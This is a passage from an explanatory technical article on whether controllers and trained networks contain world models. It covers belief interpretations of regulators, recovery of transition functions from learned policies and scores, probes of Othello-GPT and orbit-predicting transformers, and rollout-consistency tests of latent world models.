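These beliefs also have to update consistently. Suppose the switch is on and the sensor reads 20. A perfect reasoner would know the temperature exactly, but the switch stays on, and "on" still means between 14.4 and 22. The definition permits a device to discard information in this way, because the new belief only has to include every state that the evidence leaves open.

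The theorem is that a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can read it as having consistent beliefs about its environment, under which it always meets its goal. This needs fewer assumptions than the internal model principle. It also applies to a system that regulates itself, as an animal does with its body temperature, and the beliefs are still about the environment. However, the proof is short because the beliefs are just the safe combinations, sorted by the device's state. For the thermostat, only the observer uses the tank's equation, to calculate the two ranges. The switch can't be run forward to predict a temperature, so the theorem doesn't show that the thermostat has a working model.

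The beliefs can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so can have only one, unchanging belief. The equivalent for the tank is a heater fixed at a power of 2. Water that starts between 15 and 25 degrees stays in that range, so an observer can give the heater the permanent belief that the water is between 15 and 25. If the observer starts with the smaller collection that contains only 20 degrees, the belief is that the water is at exactly 20. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and determine where to look next. Because their theorem covers both the doorstop and the detective, Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin with a model.

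In the internal model principle, a model maps real states to controller states. Baltieri and colleagues interpret each controller state as standing for the set of all real states that map to it, and they prove that this set is always a consistent possibilistic belief. For the poorly mixed tank with its heater off, a model state of 20 stands for every pair of temperatures that averages 20. One step later, the model state is 16 and stands for every pair that averages 16.

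Beliefs obtained in this way are unusual in two ways. They never overlap, because each real state maps to only one model state, whereas the thermostat's two beliefs both include 20 degrees. They also change without using observations. This suits the controller that stores the number q, because once the error is gone, q stays at 0.5, which an observer can read as the belief that the disturbance is −1, and further sensor readings add no information. A Kalman filter keeps using its readings and its beliefs overlap, so Baltieri and colleagues regard belief interpretations as the more general idea.

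### Do the beliefs belong to the device or the observer?

The same heater can be read as believing that the water is at exactly 20 degrees or only that it is somewhere between 15 and 25, which may suggest that the belief is really the observer's. Virgo and colleagues accept much of this in their 2025 paper. They say an observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing that, and none of these seems to be a property of the system alone. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires as a stance that people can choose to take. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) applies the same idea to outward behaviour, without reference to internal states, so a lookup table and a working model that behave identically support the same readings.

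They reply that an interpretation can be optional without being arbitrary, because the device's behaviour rules out most interpretations, as it ruled out beliefs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the counter, and the patterns that make the others possible are real features of the device. They also suggest ways to reduce the observer's role. A theorist could study every possible boundary, goal and interpretation at once, or score interpretations numerically to rank them. For living things, the good set might simply be all the states in which the organism still exists.

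Evidence from outside the device can narrow the choice further. The 2021 paper mentions two kinds, what a designer intended and what evolution selected for. Another is a test of the counter's sensor. If the sensor is right four times in five, only one row of the table gives beliefs that are correct as well as consistent. But if the rule were to choose the correct reading, replacing the sensor would change what the counter believes without changing anything inside it, and no device could have false beliefs about its sensor.

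Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) show in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* that a device's structure can come to match its surroundings without determining what its states mean. They consider a robot that can check from the inside whether two sequences of actions that lead to the same internal state always lead to the same sensor reading. If such sequences do, and if the robot and its surroundings can together get from any combined state to any other, then internal and external states can be matched so that matched states give the same reading and stay matched after every action. No designer has to build this match in. Weinstein and colleagues still hold that any assignment of meanings to the internal states is "inherently arbitrary", just as a word's sound is unrelated to what it names.

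The amount of calculation left to the interpretation map matters more to an engineer. Someone reading a Kalman filter only needs to know that one number is a mean and the other a variance, because the filter has already calculated them. A device that just stored every "cold" and "warm" report in order would support the same beliefs as the counter, but only if the map counted the reports and applied Bayes' rule to them.

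## How much of the world can be recovered from a learned policy?

Many learned controllers have no transition function for an engineer to inspect. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring high rewards, without storing a prediction of the next state. It may still learn a good deal about its surroundings. One way to find out how much is to ask whether someone could work out the transition function from only the agent's policy, or the scores behind it.

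### Values in a maze

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated its scores from a model, but an agent can also learn such scores from experience. For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of four squares, in the clockwise order A, B, G and C, with the goal at G. G has a value of 1, and the value of any other square is the best score among the actions available there. An action's score is 0.9 times the value of the square it leads to. In a procedure called Q-learning, the agent starts with all its scores at zero. After each move, it shifts the score of the action it took part of the way towards 0.9 times the value of the square it has reached, and then forgets the move. Eventually B and C have a value of 0.9, and A has a value of 0.81.

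In a maze like this, the value of a square is γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9, and d is the distance to the goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that an agent's scores may not determine where a move leads. Suppose somebody has the scores but no map. The score for moving clockwise from A is 0.81. If the move doesn't involve chance, it must lead to a square with a value of 0.9, which could be B or C, because both are one step from the goal. If it might involve chance, there are more possibilities. For example, a 47 percent chance of reaching G and a 53 percent chance of staying at A would give the same score.

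Different transition functions can produce exactly the same values, a problem researchers call value equivalence. An agent with perfect scores for one goal may therefore have learned too little for us to determine the dynamics. To recover more of them, we need an agent that is good at more goals, or rewards for which fewer transition functions produce the same values.

### Either-or questions

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a policy which does well at enough goals approximately determines the environment's transition function. They assume a fully observable environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The policy takes a goal and the history so far, and always returns the same action for the same input.

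A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Some goals allow several sequences, and the agent needs to complete only one. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2, for example, the agent's chance is at least 80 percent of the best possible.

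Suppose a tank of water is either cold or hot, and its heater is faulty. When the water is cold, the command "on" makes it hot with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing. Hot water cools down again, so the agent can make as many attempts as it likes. The agent's goal is either to start with "on" and then have at most k of the next ten attempts succeed, or to start with "off" and then have more than k succeed. The agent can't affect how often the heater works, so its first command is in effect a bet on whether more than k attempts will succeed.

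| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Best first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | off |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | off |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | on |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | on |

A perfect agent switches from "off" to "on" when k reaches 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for the heater's probability. The exact match is partly luck, since any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the agent switch at the same place. A worse agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it could bet either way when k is 6 or 7, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

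If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the first command adds one, so ten attempts give a depth of 21. The error is at most 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one with δ = 0.5. With 1,000 attempts, the bound for the second agent falls to 0.02. So even if an agent often fails, its policy determines the probabilities accurately, provided its failure rate stays below the same limit on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, the estimate from a perfect agent's policy at depth 21 could be anywhere between zero and about 0.04.

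Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at a depth setting of 10 to 0.031 at 200, then stopped falling. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

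However, these agents were model-based. Each learned a transition function from its random steps and planned with it, and the researchers then recovered that function from the policy alone. The experiment shows that the questions work, but not that model-free training produces policies good enough for the same method.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The goals have to extend over several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it can achieve with its first action, but is not guaranteed to do well on longer goals. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome. Suppose the tank has two heater switches that work equally often. Then either switch is optimal, whether both work every time or hardly ever. The policy is therefore compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that a switch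 works.

This result concerns limits on individual probabilities. If the agent always picks the left switch, we learn that the left switch works at least as often as the right, but we can't rule out any particular value for either switch's probability of working.

### Random choices and hidden states

Some agents choose at random, and most can't observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomised policies, the failure rate δ has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between "on" and "off" would succeed half the time on every question about the heater, which is always at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the heater. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference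 is large enough, so the questioner can look for the point where its preference changes.

Cifuentes also finds simpler questions that work for agents with fixed choices. They compare an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures, instead of counting successes. With the faulty heater, three successes in a row are more likely (0.343) than a single failure (0.3), but four in a row are less likely (0.24). A perfect agent's answers to these two questions put p between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the one from ten attempts. This method also requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals.

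The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even for an agent with no thermometer. The goals have no deadline, so the agent can make its bet with the first command and send the rest at random. Eventually it will have made ten attempts with cold water, and these will succeed as often as any other agent's. Only the first command requires knowledge, and the agent may achieve its goal without ever learning that it has.

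Cifuentes accepts that the result depends on defining goals by the true state of the environment. If goals referred only to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. Both points matter for control. For example, a heating system that eventually reached the right temperature by sending random commands would be useless.

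### Working back from the scores

An agent's scores contain more detail than its choices. The method that Letcher and colleagues propose, P-learning, uses them to search for a transition function. If M_g(s′) is the reward for arriving in state s′ under goal g, plus the discounted value of continuing from there, then correct scores satisfy

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M_g(s′).

Q-learning adjusts the scores to fit the environment, while P-learning keeps the scores fixed and adjusts P. P-learning starts with a guess at P, calculates the scores that the guess implies, and changes the guess to reduce the squared difference between those scores and the agent's actual scores.

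In the ring of four squares, suppose the first guess is that moving clockwise from A leads to each square with equal probability. For the goal at G, this implies a score of 0.812, almost the same as the true 0.81. One goal gives the method very little to correct. Now suppose that the agent has also learned scores for reaching B:

| Square | Value when the goal is G | Value when the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
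| A | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| G | 1 | 0.9 |

For this goal, the guess still implies 0.812, but the agent's score for moving clockwise from A is 0.9. The two scores together show that the move leads to a square with values of 0.9 and 1, and only B has both.

Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal can be enough if the environment is finite and deterministic. No two states can have the same M, a condition that almost every possible reward function meets. The ring with a single reward at G is an exception. Giving every square its own random reward would almost certainly make each square's value different, which would remove the tie between B and C.

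When moves involve chance, a score gives only an average over the possible next states, so each goal contributes one equation. Recovering the probabilities of those states generally takes as many suitable goals as there are states in the environment. If the researcher already knows which N states a move could lead to, N − 1 suitable goals are enough, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Extra policies or discount factors can't always replace extra goals. For any number of states from four upwards, some environments can't be identified from any single-goal reward, even with the scores of every policy at every discount factor.

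The researchers tested the method on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares in four connected rooms. After recovering the transition function, they used it to plan for two goals that the agent hadn't trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result of planning in the recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always work | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves by 90 degrees | 4 | Within about 1 percent of optimal |
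| Four squares teleport the agent to the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1 percent of optimal |

The single goal in the first version had a random penalty on each square, to avoid ties. In the windy version, the researchers gave the method the information that a move could lead only to the present square or one of its four neighbours, so N = 5 and the theory requires four goals. The teleporting version needed far fewer than the 68 goals that would guarantee success, probably because most of its moves still have only one possible outcome.

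Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has a continuous range of states. The agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip, although the theory calls for goals that cover the whole state space. Its scores were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered dynamics had an error of only 0.00012. The researchers then used the recovered model to plan for a more distant target, defined by the angles and turning speeds of both joints. All three plans were close to optimal, even though no training reward had depended on speed. The scores still depend on speed because how fast the arm is turning affects where the fingertip goes next.

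Some of this accuracy may come from the method. The network predicts the present state plus a correction that starts close to zero. An arm hardly moves in a short time step, so the predictions are close even before training. The planning results are better evidence, because a model that predicted no movement would be useless for planning.

A similar doubt applies to Letcher and colleagues' experiment with MountainCar, in which a car has to get out of a valley. One agent trained on positions and another on velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different aims can encode similar models. But if two agents learn separately and end up with nearly the same errors, the errors could also come from the procedure the researchers applied to both.

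Their comparison of 42 network sizes on Reacher is stronger evidence that the agent's learning matters. Networks that earned more reward on the training goals also yielded more accurate dynamics, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. P-learning hasn't yet been tried on very large environments, and it doesn't cover partial observation or agents that learn a policy without scores.

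### How much one policy reveals

Somebody who sees only an agent's actions, for only one goal, can still learn something. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much. Their environment has n states and m actions, and the observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities, treating every possible set as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the state. The result is that this policy carries exactly

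n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. It holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

The proof relies on counting policies. A policy with no memory and no random choices assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. In almost every environment, exactly one of them is optimal. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of them, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

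For a tank with 100 temperatures and 10 heater powers, this comes to about 332 bits. Storing the policy as a plain table, with one of 10 commands for each temperature, takes the same space, so no policy of this form could hold more information. The theorem shows that, for an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the table's full capacity provides information about the tank. An engineer who already knew that more power means more heat would learn less, since the result requires the observer to treat all actions alike beforehand.

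The figure also applies to many agents that look only one step ahead. This doesn't contradict the second theorem of Richens and colleagues, because Harwood and colleagues measure how far the observer's expectations move, while Richens and colleagues ask which values the observer can rule out. Suppose again that the tank has two switches, each with an unknown chance of working, and that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Learning that the left switch is the better one gives one bit of information and raises its expected chance of working from 1/2 to 2/3, but its actual chance could still be almost anything.

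The same comparison explains why a single goal revealed so much more of the world in P-learning. An action is one choice out of m, but a score is a real number whose digits can identify the next state. How much of the world someone can recover therefore depends on whether they have the agent's scores or only its actions, as well as on what the agent has learned.

### Recoverable information and a model in use

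Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that an agent able to handle a wide range of long goals must have learned a world model. They argue that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning the transition function. A planner can use the transition function to work out a good policy for any goal, and Richens and colleagues use their questions to recover the transition function from the policy. If so, model-free training doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, and an agent can't perform reliably on long goals in an environment that is too complicated to model.

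This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem because the recovered model can predict what happens next. Richens and colleagues also compare their method with research that looks for models inside neural networks. Researchers in that field often take it as evidence of a model if they can decode facts about the world from a network's internal activity. Recovering a model from the policy requires less access to the agent, and it works for any agent that meets the conditions, regardless of how the agent works inside.

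But the theorem's premise is about the policy's inputs and outputs, so the theorem applies to anything with the same ones. Someone could write down the first command for each question about the heater, "off" up to k = 6 and "on" from k = 7, and the questioner would recover 0.7 from this list. A table with enough entries to meet the theorem's full conditions would be enormous, as Block's was, but it would yield the whole transition function in the same way. The table doesn't calculate any odds or predict any temperatures; the questioner does both after working out the probabilities.

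Similarly, a port's record of water levels contains much the same information as the settings of Kelvin's tide predictor, but only the predictor can calculate next year's tides when someone turns its handle.

Richens and colleagues accept part of this. They state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form of any internal model. The theorems do establish that the information had to get into the policy somehow. Training may have put it there, or a designer who already knew the probabilities may have written the table. "Must have learned" is fair for an agent that started with no such knowledge, but it goes beyond what the theorem proves about the finished policy.

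The questioner also has to know what the agent's goals were and that the agent is good at achieving them. If a broken device always sent "on", the questioner would conclude that the heater never works. Richens and colleagues point out that if we instead assume the agent acts consistently on its own beliefs, the same questions recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true. But this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

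P-learning has a similar problem when the scores fit more than one model. Letcher and colleagues prove that the basic version then returns the solution nearest to its starting guess, so part of the recovered model comes from the researcher's choice of guess. Without a constraint, the method can also return negative probabilities, which can hardly be what the agent believes.

The paper describes the Reacher results as a sign of hidden abilities to generalise. The scores did contain the information needed to reach the target speeds, but it was the researchers who extracted the dynamics, gave the resulting model a new reward and computed a new policy on a grid of states. The agent had learned scores for four fingertip positions, and nothing in the experiment shows that it could have reached the target speeds by itself.

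With the original faulty heater, a device that calculates the odds and a table give the same answers, so the questions recover the same probability from each. As with the tank's tables, the difference appears when something changes. If somebody replaces the heater with one that works half the time, changing 0.7 to 0.5 in the device that calculates the odds moves the point where it switches bets from 7 to 5 for ten attempts and from 14 to 10 for twenty. The table needs new entries for each number of attempts.

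## Do trained neural networks run working models?

The table of bets on the faulty heater revealed the heater's probability without predicting any temperature. A trained network could be like that table, so researchers also look inside it. A probe may be able to read a quantity, such as a temperature, from the network's latent state, and changing that state may then change the output as it should. The network may also carry the quantity forward in time, so that ten steps of its own calculation end where ten real steps would. Only checking for this last ability tests the commuting condition.

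The single neuron that controlled the tank with the late sensor shows the difference. Its total is 10 minus 0.4 times the water's present temperature, so a probe can calculate from a total of 4 that the water is at 15 degrees. If an experimenter adds 1 to the total, the probe's reading falls to 12.5 degrees and the command rises from 4 to 5, which is right for water at 12.5 degrees. The probe and the intervention both succeed, but no part of the neuron calculates the next temperature.

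### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it nearly always predicted legal moves.

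Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify it as black, white or blank from Othello-GPT's latent state. Linear probes did badly, but small neural networks could recover the board. To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, they changed its latent state to match a slightly different board. Its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour. The difficulty with colour is again one of coordinates. The players alternate, so a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" at every move, and no fixed weighted sum of the latent state gives its colour. With the new labels, linear probes were accurate by the network's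 fourth layer, and adding a suitable list of numbers to the latent state changed the predicted moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network that keeps an internal state up to date. The probes and interventions show that the network's latent state represents the board and that this representation affects the output. They don't show that the network computes each board by updating the previous one, because it receives the whole list of moves every time and could work out each board from scratch.

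According to a 2024 analysis, Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a local pattern. One rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on a certain square, and the next two squares in the row hold an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own, the opponent's disc flips. The network could still have a working model, because enough local rules could produce the right board in every game, just as a transition table can predict the tank's temperature from separate entries. But the network would get the board wrong wherever it lacked a rule, and correcting one rule wouldn't correct the others.

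### Do the networks reuse what they have learned?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks do when they learn a new task. For Othello, they gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, briefly retrained the network on a few labelled games, and checked its predicted labels for other games. If the network relies on the board, it should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and should often predict different labels for games that reach different boards. They repeated this with many sets of labels and scored both properties, with 1 as a perfect score.

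A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, was trained to predict Othello moves. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. The same kind of network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they retrained a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one.

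The legal moves alone can't form a working model of the game, because two boards may allow the same moves now but different ones after the next turn. In the same way, the temperature of the tank's upper half didn't determine its own next value. A network that kept only the legal moves would have to go back to the full list of past moves at each turn.

Their most striking experiment concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) They then retrained the network to output the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to

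m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The forces came out badly wrong. A program that searches for formulas to fit the network's answers found a different law in each of five sets of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

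Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins were unrelated before training. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

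Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because otherwise small errors grew until the predicted planet flew off or fell into the sun. They then varied how many past positions the network received:

| Past positions | R² for probes of force | R² for probes of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
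| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With only two positions, the network has to calculate something close to the force. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

2r(t) − r(t−1) + a(t)(Δt)²,

where r is now the planet's position as a vector and a is its acceleration, which gravity determines. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The longer record also gave better predictions, because the fit averages out noise.

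Liu and colleagues regard the force version as real understanding and the ellipse version as curve-fitting. Both can meet the commuting condition, because a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on the ellipse, and vice versa. Their predictions would differ if something pushed the planet. The two latest positions would soon reflect its new velocity, while a fit to a hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. But the simulated planets in both studies moved undisturbed, and the probes show only that the forces can be read from the network, not that the network uses them.

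### Latent rollout consistency

Some agents have an explicit transition function for their latent state, which allows a direct test of the commuting condition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, ran such a test on three well-known designs. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, using LeJEPA's regularisation method, and a separate planner chooses its actions.

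Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent model faithful if it meets the commuting condition for every state and action, and if different states of the environment always have different latent states. The second requirement is stricter than Baltieri and colleagues' definition, which lets a model leave things out. To measure how nearly the first holds, they start the model from a real observation, give it the actions that actually followed, and let it run for H steps without further observations. They then compare its latent state, ẑ, with the latent state z that the encoder produces from the real observations. For each number in the latent state, the score is

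R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where the sums are over many episodes and z̄ is the average of z. A weighted average of these scores gives the latent rollout consistency, or LRC. Suppose that a model of the tank predicts 12, 14, 18 and 20 degrees in four episodes, and the real values are 10, 14, 18 and 22. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations from the average to 80, so the LRC is 90 percent.

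To show that probes can't replace this measurement, they first tested a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model. The task was CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They then corrupted one part at a time:

- With the true state as the latent state and noise in the transitions, probes still read the state perfectly, while the LRC and the reward both fell.
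- When they also passed the state through a reversible nonlinear function, linear probes did badly even without noise. Nonlinear probes remained perfect at every noise level, although the predictions were just as bad as before.
- With exact transitions and noise in the encoder, probes still did well and the reward could stay high even as the LRC collapsed, because the rollout magnified the encoder's small errors.

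A probe can miss bad transitions. In the tank example, a device that stores the temperature correctly but uses 0.9 in its equation instead of 0.8 would pass any probe test made just after a reading. But if it then ran for five steps from 20 degrees with the heater off, it would predict 11.8 degrees, while the real water would cool to 6.6.

### High reward, poor prediction

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained the agents on CartPole and two other simple tasks: Pendulum, where a motor swings a pole upright, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm touches a target. Some agents received the true state and others only images. The test data came from 1,000 episodes of largely random actions in each task. These are some of the CartPole results:

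| Agent | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image, plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | One image, plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 received nearly as much reward with an LRC of 5 percent as with one of 83 percent. An agent that receives a new observation at every step can correct its errors as it goes, just as feedback masked the effect of the wrong coefficient in the insulated tank's controller. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the poor transition function. That would fit Letcher and colleagues' success in recovering dynamics from scores.

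LeWM, by contrast, predicts 30 steps well but can't swing the pole up from images, perhaps because the whole movement takes much longer than 30 steps. Its planner has no learned policy to fall back on.

With image inputs, the predicted pole angles of all three agents left the real path within 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider equate 30 steps to 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one passage and 0.3 in another. Probes recovered positions well in most cases, with errors 0 to 7 percent as large as those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were 3 to 22 percent as large as the control's, and agents that received images did much worse than those that received the true state.

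A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the encoder has to work out velocity from several. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one image, the velocity error on CartPole rose to about 130 percent. Supplying the true velocities at the start of the rollout reduced it to 1–2 percent. With three images, supplying the true velocities also raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 29.6 to 80.8 percent. Doing so didn't help DreamerV3, and it didn't fully close the gap between images and the true state for TD-MPC2 and LeWM.

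Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the coordinates used to describe the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through a reversible nonlinear function with up to three layers, so no information was lost. LeWM still solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three. Klindt and colleagues' guarantee for LeJEPA assumes independent Gaussian variables, which CartPole's are not, since the pole's velocity changes its angle.

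Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the agents solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. Their evidence is strong for agents that receive images. But the version of LeWM given the true state had an LRC of 99.9 percent after 30 steps and solved CartPole, so a learned transition function can be both accurate and useful.

The comparison between agents is also uneven because half of LeWM's training episodes used the same kind of random actions as the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task and may rarely have encountered many of the test states. All three tasks are small and deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as a judgment of every latent world model.

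### A harder task and a closer link with reward

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, applied a similar test to five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated cheetah-running task. The test rolls the latent state forward five steps, reads a set of quantities from it, and compares them with the same quantities from the real outcome. The prediction error is measured relative to how much these quantities normally vary.

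| Weights | Prediction error | Error in predicted reward | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.91 | 0.042 | 13.3 |
| 5 million | 0.30 | 0.028 | 26.1 |
| 19 million | 0.28 | 0.053 | 91.5 |
| 48 million | 0.36 | 0.031 | 43.9 |
| 317 million | 2.62 | 0.091 | 0.9 |

Networks that predict worse also tend to perform worse here, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest network's transition function is far worse than the others', but its error in predicting rewards is only moderately higher. Vakalis therefore recommends testing the transition function as well as the predicted rewards.

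Five networks on one task are weak evidence, and none of them ran well. On two other tasks, the largest network scored between about 800 and 930, and its prediction error was low. Vakalis also found that scaling the reward errors by the normal variation in rewards ranks the five networks correctly. The errors may therefore have seemed uninformative partly because of how they are usually reported.

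### What training puts into the latent state

A network can't carry a quantity forward if the quantity never enters its latent state. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026), a model similar to DreamerV3 received images that depended on four hidden quantities and a much more conspicuous distraction. A linear probe recovered the four quantities from the images with an R² of about 0.85, so the information was available to the model.

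When Vakalis trained the model to predict a single reward, a weighted sum of the four quantities, a probe recovered all four from the latent state with an R² of only 0.10. When he trained it to predict all four, the R² was 0.765. The part of the model that made the predictions also had a different form in each version, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the number of targets caused the difference.

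A second experiment kept the form fixed and varied the number of independent targets from one to four. Each time, the number of quantities that a probe could recover above a set threshold matched the number of targets. Giving a single target more weight in training still produced only one recoverable quantity, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. The same pattern appeared, with weaker recovery, when the targets were values of the kind that reinforcement learning uses.

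An additional target provides new information only if it can't be calculated from the others. For two tanks at temperatures p and q, the target 2p + 2q adds nothing to p + q, but p − q does, and together p + q and p − q determine both temperatures. For a similar reason, Letcher and colleagues needed several goals to recover transition probabilities from an agent's scores.

The rule covers only quantities that the rest of the training leaves out. In another environment, where every image showed the four quantities plainly, the models learned all four by reconstructing the images, without help from the reward. But having the information in the data isn't always enough. In a further environment, Vakalis hid a coefficient, like the tank's 0.8, that can be worked out only from successive observations. A simple calculation on pairs of observations recovered it with an R² of 0.81, yet probes found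 no trace of it in the latent states of five trained models. Using the coefficient to improve predictions would have reduced the total training loss by only about 0.3 percent.

When Vakalis added the coefficient as a target, one model's latent state came to contain it (R² of 0.78). Another model memorised its training episodes until Vakalis gave the target ten times as much weight. These experiments concern what the latent state contains, and Vakalis points out that a model may contain a quantity and still compute its next value wrongly.

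### Planning in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence of forward calculation comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game through model-free reinforcement learning. It performs three rounds of internal calculation before each move and keeps its memory between moves. In earlier work, showing it the first image ten times before it moved raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percent, which suggests that it uses the extra time to plan.

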